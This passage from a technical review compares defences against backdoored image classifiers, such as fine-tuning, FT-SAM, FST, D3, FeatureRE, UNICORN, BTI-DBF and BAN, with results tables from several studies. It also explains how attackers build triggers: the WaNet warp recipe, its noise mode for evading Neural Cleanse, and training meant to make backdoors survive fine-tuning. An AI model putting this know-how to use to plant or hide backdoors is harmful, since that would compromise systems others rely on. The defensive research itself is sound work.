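where f is the model and y the correct label of picture x. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The push that a picture exerts on the score for its correct label is proportional to 1 − p. A picture that the model gets right with a probability of 0.5 exerts a push of 0.5, but one with a probability of 0.999 exerts a push of only 0.001. A backdoored model already classifies clean pictures well, so they hardly change its weights. They also never contain the overlay, so the loss stays the same whether or not the model responds to it.

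Zhu and colleagues checked this on a Blended model by comparing the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer before and after 100 passes over the clean data. Most changed only slightly. The researchers also ranked the neurons by trigger-activated change (TAC) and found that the gradients, which determine how far training moves each weight, were small everywhere and no larger for neurons with high TAC. Fine-tuning therefore had no tendency to change the backdoor-related neurons more than the others.

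Fine-tuning on more clean data lowered the attack success rate only a little, from 88.0% with 1% of the training set to 82.2% with 5% and 77.2% with 10%.

Another experiment supports the idea that a backdoor is more likely to survive fine-tuning when the model already fits the clean data well. Pruning lowered the Blended model's clean accuracy from 93.4% to 81.3% and left the attack success rate at 99.3%. Fine-tuning the pruned model then restored the accuracy to 92.6% and cut the attack success rate to 8.3%. The pruned model made many mistakes on clean pictures, so correcting them probably changed the weights much more than fine-tuning the unpruned model did. The same happened with several other triggers, but not with a "clean-label" attack, in which the attacker leaves the labels of the poisoned pictures correct. For that attack, the success rate was 10.8% after fine-tuning alone and 78.7%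 after pruning and fine-tuning.

### Attention distillation

*Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD; Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to guide the repair of the original.

1. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean pictures. This copy, the teacher, then stays fixed.

2. For each clean picture, the defender computes an attention map for the teacher and another for the original model, the student, after each main group of layers. The map adds up the squared activations of all channels at each position, A = Σ|Fᵢ|², and so shows which parts of the picture produce the strongest response.

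3. The defender trains the student to classify the pictures correctly and to match the teacher's maps:

   minimise the average of ℓ + β Σ ‖A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖‖

Here A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's attention maps, the sum runs over the groups of layers, and β is the weight on the matching term. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall strength, so only the pattern of attention counts.

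In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, NAD cut Blended's attack success rate from 99.97% to 4.04%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 36.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 84.95% to 81.68%. Later groups measured much higher attack success rates after NAD: 55.0% for Zhu and colleagues and 97.7% for Wei and colleagues.

The teacher probably explains much of the gap. If ordinary fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in the teacher, imitating it does little to remove the backdoor from the student. Fine-tuning left the attack working on 37% of triggered pictures in Li and colleagues' experiment, but on 82% in Zhu and colleagues' and 96% in Wei and colleagues'. Li and colleagues used a smaller network that fitted the task less well, started with a learning rate ten times as high as Zhu and colleagues', and blanked out random squares in the training pictures. All three choices could have made fine-tuning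 change the weights more. Li and colleagues also chose a different β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues' method, FT-SAM, avoids the problem of small gradients by measuring them at a different point. It looks for weights that still classify clean pictures well after a small, harmful change ε to the weights:

minimise over θ the maximum over ε of L(θ + ε), with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ.

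L is the average loss on clean pictures, ρ limits the size of the change, and T is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights. For each batch of pictures, the method

1. computes the gradient g at the current weights;
2. shifts each weight θᵢ by an amount proportional to θᵢ²gᵢ, which is approximately the worst change allowed;
3. computes the gradient again at the shifted weights;
4. uses this second gradient to update the original weights.

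The model fits clean pictures less well at the shifted weights, so the second gradient can be large even where the first is close to zero. The matrix T concentrates the change on large weights. If weights of 0.1 and 0.5 have the same gradient, the larger shifts 25 times as far. Zhu and colleagues chose this rule because neurons with large weights tended to have high TAC in their backdoored models. In a Blended model, FT-SAM produced larger gradients for the neurons with high TAC, and it changed the neurons with large weights much more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

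On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM reduced Blended's attack success rate to 4.9% and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. With only 500 clean pictures, it reduced the attack success rate to 3.0% and clean accuracy to 90.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack success rate fell to 1.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 55.5% to 50.8%.

### Feature shift tuning and the poisoning rate

Zhu and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10% in their main experiments. Min and colleagues studied lower rates, which are more realistic when an attacker can slip only a few pictures into a dataset. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and gave the defender 2% of the training set, or 1,000 clean pictures.

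Their methods treat the network as two parts. The feature extractor turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer combines these numbers into a score for each class. Min and colleagues compared five ways of training the two parts:

- training only the last layer (linear probing);
- training the whole network (ordinary fine-tuning);
- replacing the last layer with random weights and training the whole network (FT-init);
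- replacing the last layer with random weights, freezing it and training only the feature extractor (FE-tuning);
- feature shift tuning (FST), which replaces the last layer with random weights, trains the whole network and pushes the new last layer away from the old one.

FST solves

minimise L(θ, w) + γ⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖,

where θ now stands for the weights of the feature extractor, w for the new last layer and w₀ for the original one. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is large when the two layers are alike, zero when they are unrelated and negative when they point in opposite directions. Fixing the length of w stops training from lowering the inner product simply by making w enormous. Because the last layer can't return to its old weights, the feature extractor has to change for the network to keep classifying clean pictures correctly.

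The table gives the attack success rate after each method. Min and colleagues reported that linear probing and ordinary fine-tuning failed at a poisoning rate of 5%, but they showed these results in a graph, without exact figures.

| Poisoning rate and trigger | No defence | Linear probing | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-init | FE-tuning | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, BadNets | 99.99% | – | – | 20.02% | 3.70% | 0.00% |
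| 5%, Blended | 99.76% | – | – | 60.94% | 11.19% | 3.07% |
| 1%, BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.83% | 16.72% | 3.18% | 0.01% |
| 1%, Blended | 98.12% | 98.98% | 82.36% | 61.23% | 8.50% | 0.19% |
| 0.5%, BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.07% | 79.32% | 7.41% | 0.02% |
| 0.5%, Blended | 92.46% | 93.72% | 75.99% | 49.80% | 6.48% | 0.06% |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely affected either backdoor, though it worked slightly better against the overlay than the patch. Zhu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues found the reverse at a poisoning rate of 10%, where fine-tuning cut BadNets' success rate to below 2% but left Blended's at 82% and 96%. Which trigger is harder to remove seems to depend on the poisoning rate, although the groups also used different networks and amounts of clean data.

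FST worked at every poisoning rate. At rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, it left the attack success rate at 3.3% or less for Blended and 0.3% or less for BadNets. It lowered clean accuracy by one to two percentage points on most of these models, about half as much as FE-tuning did at the low rates.

Results on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, show why the push matters. FE-tuning cut the attack success rate of BadNets to 7.4% or less at all three low poisoning rates, but left that of Blended between 82% and 96%. FT-init did badly against both triggers. Min and colleagues also saw the attack success rate rise again as training with these two methods continued, and concluded that the network was gradually recovering its backdoor features. FST left Blended at 3.2% or less.

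### Does entanglement explain the effect of the poisoning rate?

Min and colleagues found that linear probing and ordinary fine-tuning worked at poisoning rates of 10% and above but failed at 5% and below. They attribute the failures to overlap between the features of clean and triggered pictures. When they plotted the features of two Blended models in two dimensions, triggered pictures formed a group separate from clean pictures of the target class at a poisoning rate of 10%, but lay among them at 1%. In the running example, the last layer at the lower rate would receive nearly the same numbers for a real airplane and for a cat under the overlay, so adjusting that layer alone could not separate them.

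This argument is partly convincing. If the features really overlap, linear probing has to fail, and the defender has to change the feature extractor. FE-tuning changes it and worked far better on CIFAR-10. In a plot of a model trained with 1% Blended poisoning, FE-tuning also separated the triggered pictures from the target class, which ordinary fine-tuning did not.

But separate features don't guarantee that the backdoor will be removed. Clean data contains no pictures from the triggered group, so training on it doesn't push the last layer to assign that group to another class. In Zhu and colleagues' Blended model, for example, triggered pictures still formed their own cluster in the feature plot after ordinary fine-tuning, and 82% of them still went to the target class. Min and colleagues' account would predict easy removal at this model's poisoning rate of 10%.

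Entanglement should make the backdoor harder to remove as the poisoning rate falls, but the results for Blended don't follow this trend either. After ordinary fine-tuning, Blended kept 84% of its original success rate at a poisoning rate of 1% and 82% at 0.5%. With Min and colleagues' simplified version of FT-SAM, Blended was strongest at the highest poisoning rate: 40.8% at 5%, 14.6% at 1% and 29.3% at 0.5%. BadNets did follow the trend with this method, rising from 3.0% to 23.7% and then to 43.0% as the poisoning rate fell.

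FE-tuning and FST may succeed simply because they discard the original last layer and force large changes to the other weights, whether or not the features were entangled. An experiment to separate this explanation from entanglement would have to measure the feature overlap directly, since two-dimensional plots distort distances, and compare methods that change the weights by the same amount. For now, entanglement is a good explanation for why retraining the last layer fails at low poisoning rates, but a weak one for how well Blended survives fine-tuning in general.

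### Moving the weights away on purpose

Wei and colleagues built a method, distance-driven detoxification (D3), on distance alone. They first drew a straight line from the backdoored weights θ₀ through the fine-tuned weights θ₁ and beyond,

θ(s) = θ₀ + s(θ₁ − θ₀), with s from 0 to 2,

and measured the model at points along it. They did this for BadNets, WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA, but not for Blended. At s = 1, where ordinary fine-tuning stops, most of the backdoors still worked, with BadNets the exception. Slightly further along the line, the attack success rate dropped sharply while the loss on clean pictures hardly changed.

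A short calculation suggests why. Let B be the loss on triggered pictures when the attacker's label counts as correct, so that a high B means a weak backdoor. If training has brought B to a minimum at θ₀, its slope there is zero, and for small steps

B(θ(s)) − B(θ₀) ≈ (s²/2) dᵀHd,

where d = θ₁ − θ₀ and H is the matrix of second derivatives of B at θ₀. Doubling the distance then quadruples the rise in B. This requires B to curve upwards in the direction of d. At a minimum it can't curve downwards, but it can be flat, and then moving along d does little to the backdoor.

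D3 moves the last layer as far as possible from its original weights while keeping the loss on clean pictures low:

minimise −‖w − w₀‖ + λ · max(0, L − ε).

The defender trains the whole network but measures distance only in the last layer, and again restricts that layer's length. Wei and colleagues set λ = 10 and ε = 0.1. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct label. Below that loss, the second term is zero, so training stops fitting the clean pictures more closely and only increases the distance.

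This is closer to FST than it looks. If w and w₀ both have length C, then

‖w − w₀‖² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w₀⟩,

so making the distance larger is the same as making the inner product smaller. The main differences are that FST starts from a random last layer and that D3 stops fitting clean pictures once their loss is low enough.

At a poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, D3 cut Blended's attack success rate from 99.9% to 0.2% and clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.3%. It did equally well at a poisoning rate of 1%, and when Wei and colleagues replaced the defender's clean data with 2,500 artificially generated pictures. Removing Blended was more sensitive to D3's settings than removing BadNets. With λ = 40, which gives more weight to clean accuracy, Blended still succeeded 23.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% for BadNets.

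Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls training and uses sharpness-aware minimisation, the technique behind FT-SAM, to place the backdoored model in a flat region of the loss landscape. This should weaken any defence that moves the weights only a short distance. At three strengths of this attack with a Blended trigger, attack success rates were still 72% to 83% after ordinary fine-tuning and 73% to 92% after FT-SAM, but at most 2.7% after D3. FT-SAM's good results against ordinary Blended models therefore don't extend to models trained this way.

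### How far the results agree

The next table compares the attack success rate of Blended in three studies, by Zhu and colleagues (2023), Wei and colleagues (2024) and Iwahana and colleagues (2025). All three used a 10% poisoning rate and 5% of clean data. A dash means that the study's main comparison did not include the method.

| Method | 2023, CIFAR-10 | 2024, CIFAR-10 | 2025, CIFAR-10 | 2025, GTSRB |
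|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.2% | 96.1% | – | – |
| NAD | 55.0% | 97.7% | – | – |
| Fine-pruning | 8.3% | 99.3% | 14.0% | 97.8% |
| ANP | 57.4% | 84.9% | 91.1% | 96.9% |
| i-BAU | 6.0% | 50.5% | – | – |
| FT-SAM | 4.9% | 11.6% | 4.5% | 60.8% |
| FST | – | – | 36.2% | 17.7% |
| SAU | – | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| D3 | – | 0.2% | – | – |

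After fine-pruning, the attack success rate of Blended was 8% in one study and 99% in another, on the same dataset and the same type of network, so a single removal figure is of little use without the experimental settings. SAU is the only method in the table with consistently low rates in more than one study, but it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points. Iwahana and colleagues' own method reduced the attack success rate to 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and 7.1% on GTSRB.

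The results for FST are the hardest to reconcile. At the same poisoning rate, Min and colleagues reported attack success rates for Blended of 0.3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on GTSRB, while the 2025 study by Iwahana and colleagues reported 36.2% and 17.7%. The gap is even larger for BadNets, which Min and colleagues removed almost completely but which kept a 100% success rate on both datasets in the 2025 study. Iwahana and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models lost almost no clean accuracy, so FST's push on the last layer may have been too weak. A weak push doesn't explain the GTSRB results, where accuracy fell by more than four points and BadNets still worked every time. D3 relies on nearly the same push as FST, so its good results also need confirmation from another group.

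According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), newer defences handle blended triggers better than methods centred on patches, but they often have drawbacks. For example, cleaning the inputs can alter harmless content, and protective training often lowers accuracy or requires control of the training process.

### Which methods restore the true class

The published measurements for Blended show which methods lower the attack success rate, but not which restore the true class. Li, Zhu, Min, Wei, Iwahana and their colleagues all scored these methods by attack success rate and clean accuracy, sometimes combined in the defence effectiveness rating.

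Feature plots give some indirect evidence. After FT-SAM, pictures with the Blended overlay no longer formed their own cluster and lay close to clean pictures. After D3, triggered pictures returned to the clusters of their original classes, but Wei and colleagues showed this only for BadNets. Neither plot shows what share of pictures the model classified correctly.

The training objectives give some reason to expect differences in recovery. Ordinary fine-tuning, NAD, FT-SAM, FST and D3 use correct labels only for clean pictures, so any recovery on triggered pictures is a side effect. SAU and Iwahana and colleagues' method also train the model to give the correct label after a harmful change to the picture or its features, which is closer to recovery. Whether this helps with an overlay depends on how closely the change resembles the overlay's effect. As with the stickers on traffic signs, a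 fair test would also need a model without a backdoor for comparison.

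## WaNet: a slight warping of the picture

BadNets and Blended add something to the picture, while WaNet only warps it slightly, so every colour in the warped picture comes from the original. People find this change hard to see, and searches for a fixed pattern cannot reconstruct it. But the backdoor is fairly easy to remove, and in most published tests a short round of ordinary fine-tuning is enough.

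### How the attacker builds the warp

Nguyen and Tran start with a small grid of random numbers and stretch it into a smooth field that covers the whole picture.

1. The attacker lays a grid of k × k control points over the picture and draws two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each point, a horizontal and a vertical offset. Nguyen and Tran use k = 4, so 32 numbers define the entire trigger.
2. The attacker divides these numbers by their mean absolute value and multiplies them by a strength s. With s = 0.5, the offsets at the control points average half a pixel.
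3. Bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves through the control points, enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. Every pixel now has its own offset, and neighbouring pixels have similar ones.
4. The attacker clips any offset that points beyond the edge of the picture, since it would leave a suspicious blank border.
5. To warp a picture, the attacker gives each pixel the colour found at its offset position in the original. That position usually falls between pixels, so the new colour is a weighted average of the nearest ones.

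The attacker repeats only the last step for each new picture.

The values of k and s must be small enough to hide the warping but large enough for the network to learn the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran found the effect almost invisible when k was below 6 and s below 0.75. If the values are too small, warped pictures look so much like clean ones that their labels act as errors in the training data, and the network does not learn the backdoor. With the chosen settings, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.55% and clean accuracy was 94.15%. Eight models with different random fields had success rates within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other, so the particular field hardly matters.

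When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone, the attack still succeeded on 96% of them.

### The noise mode and what it costs

Nguyen and Tran first trained networks only on clean and warped pictures. The attack worked, but Neural Cleanse detected it. For the target class "airplane", its search recovered a small pattern of scattered points. They concluded that the network had learned to recognise traces that the warp leaves in individual pixels, rather than the warp itself. A fixed pattern can imitate such traces.

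They therefore added a "noise mode" to the training. For each training picture, the attacker chooses at random between three treatments:

| Probability | Change to the picture | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | True class |
| 10% | The attacker's warp | Target class |
| 20% | The attacker's warp plus random offsets at every pixel | True class |

In the running example, about 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures have the exact warp and are labeled "airplane", while about 10,000 have a roughened version of the warp and keep their original labels. Pixel traces common to both warps no longer predict the label, so the network has to learn the exact warp's smooth field.

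The noise mode had the intended effect. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 93.55% of pictures with roughened warps, almost the same share as for clean pictures. The pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered for "airplane" now resembled the one it recovered from a clean model.

Models trained with and without the noise mode had similar clean accuracy and attack success. The noise mode's main drawback for the attacker is that it requires more access. The attacker has to alter 30% of the training pictures instead of 10%, and Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who runs the training. In principle, both types of altered picture could go into a poisoned dataset, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, list WaNet among the attacks that need only altered data. But an attacker who can slip only a few pictures into someone else's dataset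 cannot use the noise mode on this scale.

### Why no mask and pattern can express a warp

Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger of the form

x̂ = x · (1 − m) + p · m,

with one mask m and one pattern p for all pictures. In this formula, the new value of a pixel depends only on its old value and on two fixed numbers. In a warp, it also depends on the neighbouring pixels.

Suppose the field shifts one pixel by half a pixel to the right, so that its new brightness is the average of its own and its right-hand neighbour's. Take two pictures in which this pixel has a brightness of 100, while the neighbour's is 100 in one and 180 in the other. The warp leaves the pixel at 100 in the first picture and changes it to 140 in the second. A mask and pattern start from 100 in both pictures, so they produce the same value in both, whatever m and p are. No mask of any size can therefore reproduce the warp,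 whereas Blended's overlay fits the formula exactly.

For this reason, a pixel search cannot reconstruct the attacker's trigger. It could still detect the backdoor, because a different pattern may have the same effect on the network. The scattered points in the models trained without the noise mode were such a pattern.

### The original tests

In 2021, Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet against the main defences of the time. Neural Cleanse gave their models an anomaly index below its detection threshold of 2 on all four datasets (digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and faces). On digits and CIFAR-10, the index was lower than for clean models.

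They also removed channels in the order that Fine-Pruning prescribes. Clean accuracy was never considerably higher than attack success, so a defender could not stop pruning at a point that left a usable model without the backdoor. Their account of this test covers only the pruning and does not mention fine-tuning, the second stage of Liu and colleagues' method.

For the test with people, Nguyen and Tran made triggered copies of 25 pictures of traffic signs. They explained the attack to 40 participants and asked them which of the 50 pictures were genuine. They repeated the test for several attacks.

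| Trigger | Triggered pictures judged wrongly | Clean pictures judged wrongly | All pictures judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

WaNet was much harder to see than the other triggers, but not invisible. Participants identified about three in five warped signs, while guessing would have identified half. They sometimes recognized the warping because a round sign was not quite round or a straight edge curved slightly. Such faults are noticeable in traffic signs, which have regular shapes, and might be harder to spot in a picture of a frog.

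Nguyen and Tran concluded that no existing defence could recognise or mitigate their backdoor, but they had tested only a few defences, and later experiments contradict that conclusion.

### FeatureRE: a fixed pattern among the network's features

Wang, Mei and colleagues designed FeatureRE to search for the trigger inside the network. They split the network at the last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns a picture x into features a = A(x), and the second part, B, turns the features into a class.

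In backdoored models, they found that triggered pictures of quite different things produced nearly the same values on a small group of neurons. When these neurons take those values, the model chooses the target class almost regardless of the other features. A warp changes the pixels differently in each picture, but its effect on these neurons is nearly constant. A mask and pattern can therefore describe the trigger when applied to neuron values, although they cannot when applied to pixels.

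For each possible target class, FeatureRE trains a small network F that alters pictures, together with a mask m over the features:

minimise ℓ(B(a · (1 − m) + t · m), target class),

where t is the average of the features A(F(x)) over the defender's clean pictures. The search has three limits. F may change each picture only slightly, the masked features of the altered pictures must be close to one another, and the mask may cover no more than about 5% of the features. FeatureRE flags the class if inserting the pattern t sends more than 80% of pictures there.

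With ten clean pictures per class, FeatureRE flagged 18 of 20 WaNet models trained on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. K-arm, a faster method related to Neural Cleanse that also searches for triggers in the pixels, found only nine of the 20 WaNet models. FeatureRE found eight of ten WaNet models trained on traffic signs.

To repair a model, FeatureRE reverses the sign of the activations under the mask and leaves the other activations unchanged. This cut WaNet's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98.17% to 0.04%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.84% to 91.79%. With the same few pictures, NAD left the attack success rate at 27.5% and i-BAU at 6.8%, and both lowered clean accuracy by more than four percentage points.

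### UNICORN: learning the space in which the trigger is simple

The same group took a more general approach a year later. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, define a trigger as a mask and pattern in some other representation of the picture:

x̂ = φ⁻¹(φ(x) · (1 − m) + t · m).

The function φ converts the picture into the other representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. For a patch, φ changes nothing and the formula reduces to the one in Neural Cleanse. For a warp, φ could produce a representation in which one number records how far the picture has been bent along the attacker's field. That number is zero for ordinary pictures and the attacker sets it to one in every triggered picture, so in this representation the warp is as simple as a white square.

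The defender does not know φ, so UNICORN trains two networks to approximate φ and its inverse while it searches for m and t. It requires that converting a picture to the new representation and back leaves it almost unchanged, that the mask covers at most about 10% of the new representation, and that the triggered picture still looks like the original. It also requires that the part of the inspected model's internal activations that carries the trigger produces the target class even when combined with the rest of the activations from a different picture.

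Wang, Mei and colleagues measured how often the recovered trigger made the model assign unseen pictures to the target class. On a ResNet-18 with a WaNet backdoor, UNICORN's trigger worked on 99.95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 61.90% for the pattern from Neural Cleanse. Across eight architectures on the same dataset, UNICORN's rate for WaNet ranged from 84% to 100%. Removing the condition on activations lowered the rate on an EfficientNet-B0 from 85.93% to 58.82%.

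The average over all attacks and networks was 95.60%. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a review of the US research programme that funded the work, repeats this figure and describes UNICORN as robust. But the figure is weak evidence that UNICORN has found the attacker's trigger, because a search that can train two networks to alter pictures may find a way to mislead even a model that has no backdoor. In later comparisons, UNICORN did less well at telling backdoored models from clean ones, which is the important test.

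### BTI-DBF: starting from the ordinary features

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, argue that FeatureRE and UNICORN begin with the hardest part. A defender knows nothing about the backdoor but has clean pictures, so their method, BTI-DBF, first identifies the features that the model uses for ordinary classification. It looks for a feature mask m that minimises

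ℓ(B(a · m), y) − ℓ(B(a · (1 − m)), y),

where y is the correct class. The features under the mask should be enough to classify clean pictures, while the remaining features should lead to wrong answers. The method then trains a generator to make small changes to pictures that leave the masked features as they were and change the remaining ones as much as possible. If the backdoor uses those remaining features, the altered pictures should activate it, and the class that the model assigns to most of them is the likely target.

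This procedure does not have to search each class in turn. It took about a minute on CIFAR-10, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time.

Xu, Huang and colleagues trained ten WaNet models with different target classes and ran each method five times on every model. The table shows how often each method identified the correct target class.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset (100 classes) |
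|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 16% | 36% | 20% |
| FeatureRE | 18% | 32% | 34% |
| UNICORN | 86% | 34% | 28% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The result for BTI-DBF depends on where the defender cuts the network. On CIFAR-10, it always identified WaNet's target when it used features from the 15th or 17th layer, but only 62% of the time at the 13th and 20% at the 11th. For BadNets, it identified the target 94% of the time even at the 11th layer. The network seems to need more layers to turn a warp into a distinct signal than to do the same for a patch.

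To repair the model, the defender trains it to give the altered pictures their correct labels and to produce similar features for each picture and its altered copy. The defender alternates this training with new searches for the trigger for five rounds. WaNet's attack success rate fell from 99.59% to 0.94% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on GTSRB, while clean accuracy fell by 3.7 and 2.3 points, respectively. On the ImageNet subset, the attack success rate fell to 3.4%.

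### BAN: disturbing the weights

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *BAN* that the objective in the first step of BTI-DBF doesn't limit the size of the mask. The search can therefore lower the loss just by classifying all features as ordinary, which leaves almost no features in which to look for the backdoor. In their tests, the original method flagged only seven of 20 WaNet models, but it flagged 18 with a penalty on the size of the mask.

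This does not directly contradict the 100% in the previous table. Xu, Huang and colleagues tried to identify the target class in models that had a backdoor, whereas Xu, Liu and colleagues tried to determine whether a model had a backdoor at all, which is harder and is the first question a defender faces.

The BAN method changes the weights instead of the picture. It multiplies each weight by a number close to 1, choosing these numbers to raise the loss on clean pictures as much as possible. In a clean model, the resulting errors spread over many classes. A backdoored model assigns many of the pictures to the target class, because the changed weights partly activate the backdoor. Results vary from one search to the next, so BAN also uses the corrected feature mask. It passes only the features outside the mask through the changed model, and flags the model as backdoored if most predictions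 fall into one class.

The next table shows how many WaNet models each method flagged, out of 20 for each architecture. The last column shows how many of 60 clean models each method flagged by mistake.

| Method | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 11 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 15 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| UNICORN | 20 | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF with the penalty | 18 | 16 | 14 | 9 |
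| BAN | 20 | 20 | 19 | 0 |

UNICORN found nearly all the WaNet models but also flagged a third of the clean ones. Neural Cleanse flagged 34 of the 60 WaNet models and none of the clean ones, even though its masks cannot represent a warp.

Results differ most for FeatureRE. It detected 90% of WaNet models on CIFAR-10 in its designers' test and 75% on the same architecture in this one, but Xu, Huang and colleagues found that it identified the right target in only 18% of trials. All four methods did well on WaNet when their own designers tested them. No later group among these has tested BAN in the same way, so its lead needs confirmation.

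The newer methods also have weaknesses. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that a WaNet backdoor stood out more among a model's features than a BadNets backdoor, and that methods built to find prominent features could miss the patch. On ResNet-18, for example, FeatureRE flagged only 14 of 20 BadNets models, while Neural Cleanse flagged all 20. *REFINE* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF reconstructed a BadNets patch well, but that its reconstruction of the Blended trigger was quite different from the real one. A warp that people can barely see may therefore be easier to find inside the network than a visible patch or overlay.

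### Ordinary fine-tuning usually removes the backdoor

A defender who only wants a safe model may not need to reconstruct the warp. Xu, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models on clean pictures for 25 passes with a small learning rate. This was a baseline for BAN's repair method, which trains the model to classify clean pictures correctly even while its weights are disturbed.

| Trigger | Attack success before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After BAN's repair |
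|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41% | 87.81% | 1.97% |
| Blended | 100.00% | 99.99% | 4.10% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 1.10% | 0.91% |

With the same training settings, fine-tuning almost eliminated the WaNet backdoor but left BadNets and Blended nearly intact. BAN's weight perturbation made a large difference against those two, but against WaNet it improved removal by only 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by a further point. Zhu and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning had much the same effect on WaNet.

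Fine-tuning also worked on larger tasks, but it lowered clean accuracy more. On Tiny ImageNet, WaNet's attack success rate fell from 99.85% to 1.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.3% to 51.5%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the attack success rate fell to 0.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 77.0% to 66.7%.

Fine-tuning does not always remove WaNet, which survived ordinary fine-tuning in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning was also less effective against an all-to-all version of WaNet, in which the warp makes the model label images of each class as the next class. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that this attack had a success rate of 18.0% after fine-tuning, compared with 1.1% after BAN's repair.

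### How recent repair methods fare

Iwahana and colleagues also tested WaNet in their 2025 comparison. The table below includes three methods not yet described. CLP prunes channels based only on their weights. RNP and TSBD make the model unlearn clean pictures to find the backdoor's neurons.

| Method | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | GTSRB, attack success | GTSRB, clean accuracy |
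|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.59% | 93.41% | 97.07% | 93.99% |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.79% | 93.35% | 10.79% | 95.76% |
| ANP | 1.48% | 92.73% | 0.00% | 84.39% |
| FT-SAM | 1.28% | 92.57% | 0.01% | 95.36% |
| FST | 2.23% | 93.33% | 0.01% | 89.81% |
| SAU | 1.57% | 91.48% | 0.03% | 95.04% |
| Iwahana and colleagues' method | 0.52% | 92.39% | 0.00% | 95.60% |
| RNP | 87.78% | 93.40% | 0.00% | 87.75% |
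| TSBD | 83.56% | 88.14% | 94.20% | 91.82% |
| CLP | 100.00% | 10.23% | 100.00% | 20.59% |

Most methods removed the backdoor on both datasets. FST worked against WaNet, although it had no effect on BadNets in the same study. Fine-Pruning, which WaNet had supposedly defeated in 2021, also worked. Its fine-tuning stage probably explains the difference, since fine-tuning alone is very effective against this trigger.

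The methods that failed all have to identify the backdoor's neurons first. CLP left clean accuracy at about 10%, which is chance level on ten classes, and an attack success rate of 100%. This suggests that the pruned model assigned nearly every picture to the target class, with or without the warp. ANP succeeded on the two datasets in the table but failed on Tiny ImageNet, where the attack success rate stayed at 99% and clean accuracy fell from 62.4% to 36.7%.

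In Xu, Huang and colleagues' comparison, i-BAU reduced WaNet's attack success rate to 2.9% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on GTSRB, but left it at 95.9% on their ImageNet subset. It also failed against BadNets and Blended there, so the warp was probably not the reason. In the same comparison, FeatureRE rarely identified WaNet's target class on CIFAR-10, yet its repair cut the attack success rate to 0.02%. The mask may have covered the right neurons even when the altered pictures did not indicate the right class. If so, a defender can remove a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger correctly.

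### Why the warp may be easy to remove

One possible reason, already suggested for the Fine-Pruning results, is that the backdoor shares channels with the ordinary recognition of shapes and edges. Another is the noise mode, which trains the network to assign the target class to images with one exact warp and the true class to images with slightly different warps. The network has to draw a narrow boundary between them, and small changes to the weights may be enough to shift it. If so, the training that hides the backdoor from Neural Cleanse also makes it fragile.

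Fine-tuning a WaNet model trained without the noise mode could help distinguish these explanations. Fine-tuning should still remove the backdoor if shared channels are the cause, but the backdoor should survive better if the cause is the narrow boundary. Nguyen and Tran trained such models but did not report fine-tuning them. The poisoning rate may also matter, as it did for BadNets and Blended in Min and colleagues' experiments, but Zhu, Iwahana and their colleagues tested WaNet only at 10% in the comparisons cited here.

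FeatureRE, BTI-DBF and BAN evaluate their repairs by attack success and clean accuracy, not by recovery accuracy. Nguyen and Tran's network classified pictures with roughened warps almost as well as clean ones, so bending a picture this slightly hides very little of its content. After a complete repair, recovery accuracy on warped pictures should therefore be within about a point of clean accuracy, which is an unusually high standard for a trigger.

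## Input-aware triggers: a different pattern for every picture

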